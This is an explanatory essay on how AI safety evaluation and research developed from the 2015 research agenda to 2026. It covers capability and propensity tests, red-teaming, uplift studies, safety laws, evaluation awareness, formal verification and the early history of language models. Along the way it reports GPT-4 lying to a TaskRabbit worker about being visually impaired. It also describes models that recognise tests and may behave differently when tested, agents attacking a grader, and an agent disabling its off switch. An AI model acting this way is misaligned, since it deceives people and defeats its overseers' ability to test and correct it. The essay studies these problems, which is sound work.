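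The survey itself raises doubts about proofs. It suggests that good software engineering standards might be a better route to confidence in large AI systems. It also warns that formal verification might be "prohibitively expensive to the teams that are closest to building superintelligence", even if it would be best in the long run. Elsewhere, it calls for secure test-beds for AI systems at different levels of capability.

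### What evaluators measure

The modern approach took shape in May 2023, when 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits proposed testing models for catastrophic risks. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Evaluators now also use red-teaming and uplift studies.

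| Kind of evaluation | What the testers do | Example | What a reassuring result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Set tasks and measure success | Ask a model to break into a practice program | Whether better prompts or tools would bring out more ability |
| Propensity | Give a model the chance to misbehave and watch | Leave a password where an agent can find it | Whether the model behaves the same way outside a test |
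| Red-teaming | Search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour | Pay outsiders to find jailbreaks | Whether a more skilled attacker would succeed |
| Uplift study | Compare people who have the model with people who don't | Give novices a laboratory problem | Whether other people would gain more from the model |

Google DeepMind built a capability test called "Make-me-say", a game in which a model must lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. A good score suggests some skill at manipulation, but a bad score is harder to interpret because the testers may not have found the best way to use the model. GPT-3, for example, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

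Propensity is harder to test than capability. A model may say that it does not object to being switched off, but Shevlane and colleagues point out that this is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. As a precaution, they suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it has bad aims of its own. By "extreme" they mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

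This rule made early release decisions fairly simple. If a model cannot plan a serious cyberattack, its inclinations and safeguards matter much less. This is close to the deductive argument the survey called for, except that its premise, that the model lacks the ability, comes from tests. The argument fails once a model has the ability, as some now do. Developers then need evidence about the model's behaviour and safeguards, which is much harder to get.

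### From a test result to a release decision

Suppose a company promises to add strong safeguards to any model that raises novices' success at a dangerous type of laboratory work by 15 percentage points. It recruits 200 novices and gives them a harmless task that needs similar skills. Half may use only the internet, and 10 of these 100 succeed. The other half may also use the model, and 28 of these 100 succeed. (All the numbers are invented.)

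The measured uplift is 18 points, but with groups this small, chance could account for part of it. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 100) = 0.054

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 29 points, so the company has neither shown nor ruled out that the model crosses its 15-point threshold. A cautious company would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. It could add classifiers that block dangerous answers, then hire red-teamers to attack the protected model. If they found no practical way around the classifiers, the company might release the model and monitor how people used it. If they broke through in an afternoon, the company could improve the classifiers, offer the model only to approved users or cancel the release.

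*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that multiple developers' tests can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Developers have responded by adding safeguards to the models they host, but this is not practical for open-weight models.

People chose the 15-point threshold in the example by judgement, and the agenda's point that nobody can prove a requirement is the right one applies to it. Companies can also change their requirements, and Casper and Mindermann note that some have revised their safety frameworks after a model crossed an earlier threshold.

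A company can also make a bad decision because it lacks the right test. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update after checks that did not measure sycophancy. Any model may behave worse than testers have seen. Some developers therefore test versions of a model that do not refuse requests, which shows more of what an attacker might get from it.

### How outside testing spread

OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. One was ARC Evals (now METR), then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. It examined whether the model could get money, rent computers and copy itself, and so survive and spread without human help. In one exercise, GPT-4 wrote messages asking a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, to help with a test that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed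 to have a visual impairment.

ARC Evals found that GPT-4 was not effective at spreading on its own. But it tested only early versions of the model, not the one OpenAI released, and could not fine-tune them. Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues called for independent audits and described the supply of auditors as under-developed. They also suggested that regulators could set a minimum time for testing before release.

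Governments began to build this capacity the same year. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects the institute tested, including cyberattacks, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and influence over people. Japan and South Korea have similar institutes.

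Companies meanwhile wrote safety frameworks, which set out what they will test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed. These promises were voluntary until American states began to turn some of them into law. The table draws on summaries from the news site The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

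| State and law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

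The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. That is little money for the largest companies, so the law's effect may depend more on publicity than on fines. The duties in the table cover what a company publishes, reports and shows to auditors, but each company writes its own framework, including the thresholds.

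In late 2026, independent evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

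Evaluators with access like an employee's can see much more of a company's work than ARC Evals could when it tested early versions of GPT-4. However, unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, they depend on the company's permission, and the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings. The evaluators' reports may also be redacted, as METR's November report on Anthropic was.

### The 2015 agenda and the Singapore Consensus

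Russell and Tegmark were both on the steering committee of a later list of research priorities, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The first edition followed a conference in Singapore in April 2025 and divided safety research into risk assessment, development and control. The second, published in July 2026, adds the resilience of society as a fourth area because incidents of misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

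Much of the agenda's vocabulary is still in use. Casper and Mindermann still explain verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?", and they still give control its own chapter. Their document and the agenda quote the same sentence from a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who warned that society would reject autonomous agents without a "credible means of making them safe".

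The meaning of verification has changed since 2015, when Russell and colleagues defined it as how to prove that a system has certain formal properties. The 2026 definition also accepts "qualitative or quantitative justifications". The 2026 chapter on verification starts with red-teaming, then covers proofs and acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced models behave. The modular approach continues as research on building AI from smaller verified components.

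The 2015 agenda opens with economics, whereas the Consensus opens with risk assessment, including benchmarks, audits and uplift studies. The Consensus excludes self-driving cars, the agenda's main example, because they are narrow systems. Casper and Mindermann describe three problems that the agenda does not name: sycophancy, which they treat as a failure to specify what developers want; prompt injection, which they list among the attacks that agents must withstand; and models that recognise when someone is testing them.

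The comparison is a little unfair to the agenda, because the contributors in Singapore were describing problems that had already occurred, while Russell and colleagues had to guess. The contributors also took part as individuals and may disagree with parts of the text. Still, the new list shows that the agenda's own field continued to find its questions about building the right system useful, much more than its expectation that proofs would answer them.

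### Models that recognise a test

Language models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that can do this could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in some alignment tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned suspecting a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later on. When Apollo examined Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

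Models can also recognise a test without writing that they have. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability directly by showing models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the models answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a real need or to measure performance. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test, so four out of five gave 0.8.

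Each model's result is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test has a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors.

| Company | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
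|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

In an earlier study from 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' tasks. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different records and questions. Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions alone could change a model's result by up to 0.08.

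Some of what the models detect may be writing style. In a separate comparison, six models each judged real conversations written by all six, and each rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most like real use on average. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. The main experiment also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often models consider the question unprompted, and a model could answer dishonestly.

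Even imperfect recognition of tests matters. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, and misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. It correctly identifies 90% of tests and mistakes 20% of real situations for tests.

- In tests, it misbehaves in 0.10 × 5% = 0.5% of cases.
- In real use, it misbehaves in 0.80 × 5% = 4% of cases.

The evaluation understates the problem by a factor of eight. A tester who ran 100 tests would have a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

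These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that awareness of being tested affects how models behave. In experiments that Li and colleagues cite, altering the internal activations linked to recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour. A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use because it thinks nothing is at stake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so largely to learn about a grader they expected in their test.

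One remedy is to make tests from real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real exchange and having the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues tried removing and rewriting up to nine messages, but the original model's style still affected the scores by about as much as before. Developers can also keep some tests secret, to keep descriptions of them out of training data. Another option is to read a model's activations, though outsiders usually cannot do this with closed models.

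Evaluators who cannot trust a test have more reason to monitor models in use, but monitoring is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

### Heisenbugs and hidden simulations

The survey comes close to this problem in two places. The first is a list of dangerous software faults, which includes "Heisenbugs", or "bugs that manifest in practice but not in a debugging environment". In ordinary software, a programmer looking for a fault might add a line that prints a value, and the small delay might make two processes finish in the right order. The fault then disappears until the line is removed. Similarly, a language model's behaviour can change when the text it reads contains signs of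 a test.

The other passage is about containers for advanced AI. The survey asks whether people could keep a general AI in a virtual environment without revealing that its surroundings are simulated, and warns that a superintelligent AI with hostile goals might behave well in its container to gain trust. A researcher who took up the question about virtual environments in 2015 could have ended up designing realistic tests for today's agents.

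Evaluation awareness therefore appears only in the survey, which deserves a good deal of credit for including it. However, the survey tied deception to superintelligence, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise some tests while still failing at many ordinary tasks. The survey also did not connect its question about simulations to its question about Heisenbugs, which appears in a discussion of programming errors.

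The survey also contains early versions of other evaluation methods, but with different targets. It recommends a "red team", perhaps with prizes, to look for flaws in the software that would contain an AI, whereas today's red-teamers mostly attack the model's behaviour. It also proposes a tripwire that would go off if a contained AI passed some level of general ability. Capability thresholds in safety frameworks are similar, but they help a company decide whether to sell a product, while the tripwire would signal an escape attempt. Another suggestion is to stage false alarms to see how the AI's human operators react, and researchers now stage similar emergencies to see how the models react.

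### Proofs written by language models

Verification has had more success with ordinary software, partly because language models have become good at writing proofs. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, as Anthropic describes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the agenda's example, took 20 person-years.

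One of the new results has exactly the form that the agenda describes. It is a proof that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error if they run as a single thread and their input is below a set size. Heartbleed was a memory error, so proofs like this could prevent some of the flaws that the agenda's security section discusses.

People can accept such a proof without trusting Claude. A separate program checks every step and rejects any false one, whether the model made a mistake or meant to deceive. This is a great advantage over an evaluation, because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave well for that reason. People do still have to check that the theorem is the one they want. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list and requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list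 meets this requirement, and a model could prove that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This is the same problem as the vacuum cleaner's, but here a careful person can usually find the missing requirement.

Proofs that are easier to produce could also make AI systems safer by securing the software and hardware around them. The survey calls for containers that are "verifiably free of vulnerabilities". A proof that a sandbox never opens a network connection would hold no matter how clever the model inside was, as long as the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the software were true. Shevlane and colleagues suggest using formal verification to confirm that nobody has tampered with a model or the computers that run it.

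Engineers might one day verify every line of the program that runs a language model and show that it multiplies the right numbers in the right order without a memory error, but this would not prove that the model behaves well. The same proof would hold for a model that gives sound legal advice and for one that invents court cases, because the two can run on identical code and differ only in their parameters.

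## What was known about language models in January 2015

In January 2015 no language model was worth testing for dangerous behaviour, because none could hold a sensible conversation for long. But researchers had been predicting text for over 60 years, and several signers of the open letter had worked on the neural networks that led to GPT-3. Most of the ideas behind today's language models were already in published papers, but none of those papers described a model that could do many jobs nobody had built it for.

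### Guessing the next letter

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, measured how predictable English is by having people guess a text one letter at a time. After a wrong guess, he gave them the right letter and they moved on to the next. As Shannon reported in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), one person guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69%. With a dash for each correct guess, "READING LAMP ON THE DESK" becomes:

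`REA----------O------D---`

Most mistakes came at the start of a word or syllable, where more continuations were possible. Shannon pointed out that the shortened text contains all the information in the original, because an identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses and could fill in every dash.

A good predictor can therefore compress text. With the best possible code, a text takes up this many bits:

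bits = −Σ log₂ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

This is the pretraining loss in different units, summed over the text instead of averaged. A letter with a predicted probability of 90% adds 0.15 bits to the total, and one with a predicted probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits.

If all 26 letters were equally likely, encoding English would take 4.70 bits per letter. Shannon calculated that using the frequency of each letter reduces this to 4.14 bits, using the previous letter reduces it to 3.56, and using the previous two reduces it to 3.3. When a person could see the previous 100 letters, their first guess at the next one was right 80% of the time, and Shannon estimated that about one bit per letter would be enough. Much of English's predictability therefore comes from its words, grammar and subject matter, which a table of letter pairs can't capture.

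Shannon had also used statistics to write text in 1948, choosing each word according to how often it follows the one before. Part of it reads "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the text as a whole is meaningless.

*Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* reports that by 1996 one statistical model needed only 1.22 bits per character to predict English text. It adds that the estimate for humans was too uncertain to tell whether machines had matched them. No program at the time could write a coherent page, so a reader in 2015 might reasonably have concluded that predicting text well had little to do with understanding it.

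### A prize for compressing Wikipedia

In 2006, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched the Hutter Prize, worth up to €50,000, for compressing 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. He reasoned that a program has to predict text well to compress it well, and that predicting an encyclopedia well enough would require knowledge and reasoning. This is close to the later argument for pretraining, but Hutter treated compression as a test of intelligence, and entrants were not asked to build an assistant.

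In January 2015, the record in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, was 15.9 million bytes, or 1.28 bits per character. It had stood since 2009. The winning program combined the predictions of many small models and could not have answered a question about the articles it compressed. The rules discouraged large networks because the program's size counted towards the total. GPT-3's parameters would take up about 350 billion bytes, 3,500 times the size of the text.

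Hutter was better known among AI safety researchers for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that predicts the results of its actions and chooses those with the highest expected reward. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* mentions AIXI in discussing how an agent could trust a modified version of itself. The survey therefore drew on a theory in which prediction is half of intelligence, but used it to study agents.

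### Large language models in 2007

Most practical language models before 2015 were tables of word counts. An n-gram model looks up the last few words and gives each possible next word a probability based on how often it followed them in the training text. Google used these models for translation, speech recognition and spelling correction. Franz and Brants (2006) wrote in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that "there's no data like more data", and Google's translation researchers had trained their models on as much text as they could.

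The next year Thorsten Brants and colleagues published "Large Language Models in Machine Translation". They trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion words and measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations out of 100. Doubling the text typically added about half a point, or less when the text came from general web pages, and scores were still rising at the largest size. The trend resembles the scaling laws of 2020, although these models were tables of counts and were tested on a single task.

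The main weakness of these tables was that they predicted each word from only the few words before it, and more text could not fix this. A five-word model continuing "The keys to the old wooden cabinet" uses only "the old wooden cabinet", so it favours "is" over the correct "are". Tables of longer sequences soon become impossible to fill. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, and almost none of the sensible ones occur in any training text.

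### Networks that learn what words have in common

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, found a way around the empty tables. Their network worked like this:

1. It replaces each of the last few words with a list of 30 to 100 numbers, which training adjusts.
2. It joins these lists and passes them through a layer of simple calculations.
3. It gives every word in the vocabulary a score y.
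4. It turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next word is w) = e^(y_w) / Σ e^(y_i)

Words used in similar ways end up with similar numbers, whereas an n-gram table treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated entries. Training the network on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" therefore also raises the probability it gives to "A dog was running in a room", even if the second sentence never appeared in the training text.

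On a collection of about a million words, the best version of the model had a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the losses were 5.53 and 5.74. The best version averaged the network's predictions with those of a simple n-gram model, because the two tended to make different mistakes. On 14 million words of news, the gap was smaller, with perplexities of 109 and 117, and training took about three weeks on 40 processors. That network had about 12 million parameters. GPT-3 had nearly 15,000 times as many and was trained on over 20,000 times as much text.

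In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to predict text one character at a time. Training took five days on eight graphics chips. Given "The meaning of life is", the network continued "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". The spelling and much of the grammar are right, which is impressive for a network that started with no vocabulary, but the continuation makes little sense.

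Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google showed in 2013 how to learn the lists of numbers, known as word vectors, much faster and from billions of words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". With the best vectors in one of their papers, this arithmetic solved about two thirds of nearly 20,000 such analogies, including many about countries and their capitals, although nobody had given the program a list of capitals. This was early evidence that a system can learn facts as a by-product of predicting words.

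### Translation with one network

In September 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all at Google, published a translation system with very little built-in knowledge of language. One network read an English sentence and turned it into a list of numbers. Another wrote the French one word at a time, predicting each word from that list and the words it had already written. The system scored 34.8 on BLEU, against 33.3 for a conventional system and 37.0 for the best one at the time. It learned from 12 million pairs of sentences and could only translate.

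That same month Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described a mechanism they called attention, which let a translation network look back at particular words in the source sentence. In 2017 Google researchers made attention the main component of the transformer, the design behind GPT.

Someone who had read all these papers could have predicted better translation and more fluent text. GPT-3 was harder to predict, because nobody had shown that a network trained only to continue text could then translate or answer questions on request. It is hard to blame Russell and colleagues for not foreseeing this. They had less excuse for asking no questions about systems that produce language, because products such as Google Translate already had hundreds of millions of users.

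### What came out later in 2015

The first public surprise came in May, when Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student at Stanford, described small networks he had trained one character at a time on different kinds of text. A network trained on Shakespeare produced a speech beginning "Alas, I think he shall be come approached and the day". Another, trained on the source code of the Linux operating system, wrote plausible-looking code with comments, indentation and mostly matching brackets, but used variables it had never defined. Karpathy also found a single value inside one network that switched on inside quotation marks and off outside them, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

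In June, Vinyals and Le used the translation method to build a chatbot. They trained one version to predict the next line of dialogue in film subtitles and another on conversations from a computer help desk. When asked about the purpose of life, the subtitle version answered "to serve the greater good." It gave inconsistent answers about itself, saying it was a lawyer when a user asked what its job was and a doctor when the user asked what it did. Human judges preferred its answers to those of Cleverbot, a well-known chatbot, on 97 of 200 questions, and preferred Cleverbot's on 60.

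In November 2015, Andrew Dai and Le came closest to how later language models were trained. They first trained a network on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or to reproduce a passage it had read, and then trained it further to classify documents. Without the first stage, a network misclassified 13.5% of film reviews. Pretraining it to predict the next word reduced this to 7.6%, and pretraining it to reproduce passages reduced it to 7.2%. OpenAI's first GPT model used the same two stages in 2018, with a better network and more varied tasks. The agenda appeared in print in December 2015, almost unchanged since January.

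### What AI researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The Future of Life Institute helped fund it. The respondents answered in May and June 2016, when they could have read all the papers above. The table compares some of their median forecasts with what happened. The dates in the last column are approximate because people can disagree about when a machine first met each description.

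| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 |
| Translate most kinds of text as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Reached by about 2023 |
| Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Reached by GPT-4 in 2023 |
| Give good answers to factual questions with no definite answer | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
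| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | AI was proving such theorems by 2026, though people usually chose them |

The forecast dates for everyday language tasks were only a few years too late, while those for mathematics were decades too late. The respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by 2022, earlier than any task in the table, but no robot could do so by then.

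Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 of the survey's specific milestones. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine to happen within five and a half years, and judged that ten had. Their Brier score, which measures error, was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.29). He found that the experts were about right on the overall pace, but that text and coding had progressed faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly. His judgements were partly subjective, and the test covers only the early years.

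Grace and colleagues also asked about an argument by Stuart Russell on the risks of highly advanced AI. About 70% of respondents thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% considered work on that problem less valuable than work on other problems in the field. The researchers asked about each language task separately, so the survey could not show whether anyone expected one network to write essays, translate and program.

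### Robots, games and a cleaning robot again

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study published "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030" in September 2016. Its panel looked at a typical North American city, starting with transport and then home robots. The panel noted, as one trend among many, that language research was shifting from systems that respond to fixed requests to systems that hold a dialogue. It didn't suggest that such systems might write software or give legal advice.

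"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", from June 2016, is a more informative comparison because several of its writers went on to build language models. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and John Schulman helped to create ChatGPT. The other writers included Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. The paper improved on the agenda by describing problems that engineers could study in existing learning systems, including how to train a machine when people can check only some of its work, which later became central to language models. But its picture of the machine was much the same as the agenda's. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

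The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) mapped well over a hundred topics, including "Utility Function Security" and "Rich Understanding of Human Commands", but had no entry for language models.

OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, at first worked mainly on agents for games and robotics. It started in December 2015 with Sutskever as research director, and its first major releases were Gym and Universe, collections of games and other tasks for reinforcement learning. Its goals in 2016 included a household robot, a single agent that could play many games, and an agent that understood language. In 2017, in what was then a small project, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that one value inside it tracked whether a review was favourable. Radford then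 led the work on the first GPT.

None of these documents predicted language models clearly better than the agenda did, although they came out later, with more evidence available. The failure was widespread and included people who understood neural networks very well.

### The projects the institute paid for

In the summer of 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) puts the total funding at about $7 million, while its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts it at $6.5 million. The project summaries show what sort of machine each applicant had in mind. Some projects could fit in more than one row below.

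| Kind of system assumed | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that decide and act | 21 | Service robots, weapons, trading programs, superintelligent planners |
| Systems that learn to predict or classify | 4 | Image recognition, predictions in unfamiliar situations |
| Programs written to a specification | 2 | Proofs about software for probabilities, programs inferred from examples |
| No particular system | 10 | Forecasting, tax policy, a code of ethics, a policy centre, summer schools |

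No summary mentions a language model. Daniel Weld's summary mentions "conversational software agents" but assumes they choose what to do by searching through sequences of actions, as a robot would. Fuxin Li's summary lists language processing among the uses of deep learning, then discusses image networks and the tiny changes to a picture that can fool them.

A few projects nevertheless studied problems that language models would have. Brian Ziebart observed that "I don't know" is often the right answer, and that statistical models tend to be overconfident when a question differs from their training data. He proposed having a system assume the worst case that fits what it has seen. His examples were robots and image recognition, but ChatGPT's invention of court cases is the same kind of failure. Bas Steunebrink argued that proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions.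 He proposed putting a machine under pressure to see whether it kept to its constraints, much as evaluators now do with language models.

Long Ouyang studied programs that take requests too literally. Someone who asks for a word that starts with "a" might get the word "a", which is correct but unhelpful. People avoid this by working out why the speaker chose those words, and Ouyang wanted to give software the same ability. He later joined OpenAI and was lead author of its 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions.

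Other grantees also ended up working on language models. Percy Liang, funded to study how learning systems behave in new conditions, led the Stanford centre that introduced the term "foundation model". Owain Evans, funded to infer people's preferences from their imperfect choices, helped discover emergent misalignment. Steinhardt, whose grant was for a summer school, co-wrote the jailbreak study described earlier.

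### What the operator would have done

Christiano's project came closest to later practice. His proposal began with "autonomous goal-directed systems", which can be dangerous if their goal is wrong. Requiring a person to approve every decision would be safer but too slow and expensive. He therefore proposed to study systems "shaped by what a human operator would have done if they had been involved".

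Suppose a letting agency has 1,000 disputes over late fees each month. The owner settles 50 of them, chosen at random, and a program learns to predict her decisions without needing a utility function for fairness to tenants. The program settles the other 950 as it predicts she would. If it also predicts her decision in each of the 50 before seeing it, and gets 2 wrong, the agency can estimate that about 4% of the program's decisions differ from those she would have made.

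Christiano noted that the program might predict the operator incorrectly and that the operator might not understand a decision well enough to judge it. Both problems remain. Developers now begin RLHF by training a model on answers that people wrote, which teaches it what a person would have done. But his summary describes autonomous systems in general and does not suggest that a program might learn the operator's behaviour from a large collection of text.

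### Proposals for AI that is not an agent

People had proposed alternatives to agents before the agenda appeared. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell criticised the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, for overlooking what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ignore it or ask for another. Karnofsky argued that much more powerful software could work in the same way, showing people what it had calculated and leaving any action to them.

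Yudkowsky replied that month-long or complicated plans differ from driving routes. A tool would still need a standard for choosing which plans to show, and people might be unable to check a plan too complex for them to have found themselves. Karnofsky's description fits a chatbot fairly well, but Yudkowsky's worry about checking applies to a model that writes thousands of lines of code.

An oracle AI, which only answers questions, is one kind of tool. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an agent but could still be dangerous, for instance by manipulating the person questioning it. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* adds "Virtual AI", an agent that acts only in an abstract world and cannot tell that it acts only there. It also asks whether tools and oracles would remain tools and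 oracles if they modified themselves. Language models later became agents without modifying themselves, because programmers put them in a loop and gave them a command line.

In December 2014, about a month before the Puerto Rico conference, Christiano published a proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent does not score the outcomes of its actions. It picks the action that its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it carefully:

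- Goal-directed: choose the action a with the largest expected utility.
- Approval-directed: choose the action a with the largest expected rating of a itself.

In the earlier shutdown example, a goal-directed agent disabled its off switch. An approval-directed agent would instead compare the ratings its owner would give each action. If the owner would rate disabling the switch 0 out of 10 and leaving it alone 9, the agent would leave it alone, and nobody would have to work out a special utility for being shut down.

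RLHF has nearly the same form as Christiano's proposal. A reward model supplies the ratings, and each answer counts as an action. RLHF also shares the proposal's main weakness. Christiano's overseer thinks about each action at length, but a hurried rater may give a high score to an answer that is merely pleasant to read.

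## Whether the agent framing explains the misses

Christiano's overseer rates actions instead of outcomes, but the machine is still an agent choosing what to do. Most people who wrote about AI safety around 2015 started from an agent, even when they were looking for an alternative to one. That makes it tempting to blame this starting point for what the agenda missed. The argument has four premises:

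1. The agenda treats AI as the construction of agents, judged by how good their decisions are.
2. Such an agent keeps its objective apart from its knowledge, so safety work concentrates on getting the objective right and on proving things about the design.
3. Language models gained broad abilities from human text, without an objective about the world.
4. The missed developments all come from what this picture leaves out: abilities learned from text, an interface that accepts any text, training on approval, and properties that people can find only by testing.

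Every premise needs some correction, and the last one needs the most.

### What "agent" covers

The agenda's opening paragraph supports the first premise, and Russell, its lead author, held the same view years later. In his essay "If We Succeed" (2022), he calls the agent the central technical concept in AI and defines it as an entity that perceives and acts. He applies the concept to people, robots, software and corporations.

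*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* goes a little further. It suggests exploring the "space of possible mind designs", mentions that some minds might be optimisers and others not, and asks whether a non-optimiser would turn into an optimiser, and how quickly. So someone in this group had noticed the assumption and questioned it. But the survey's questions about tools and oracles are mostly about whether these systems would remain tools and oracles. Hardly any address how a system that did remain a tool could go wrong, for instance by flattering its user or obeying a stranger. The premise is therefore right about the emphasis of both documents, though not about everything in them.

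Russell himself has supplied good evidence for the second premise. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), he describes a "standard model" that AI shares with economics and control theory, in which people build machines that achieve objectives and then give them the objectives. He adds that for most of AI's history, researchers broke intelligence into parts, worked out each part mathematically and put the parts together. They could usually predict whether a change to the design would help. Deep learning replaced this with training the whole network at once, and nobody understands much of what goes on inside the trained network.

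One objection is that Russell and colleagues did not expect engineers to write every objective by hand. They wanted systems that learn values, perhaps in ways "explicitly inspired by the way humans acquire ethical values". But a system usually uses a learned objective the same way it would use a handwritten one. An inverse reinforcement learning system estimates a utility function and then plans with it, so the estimate and the planner remain separate parts.

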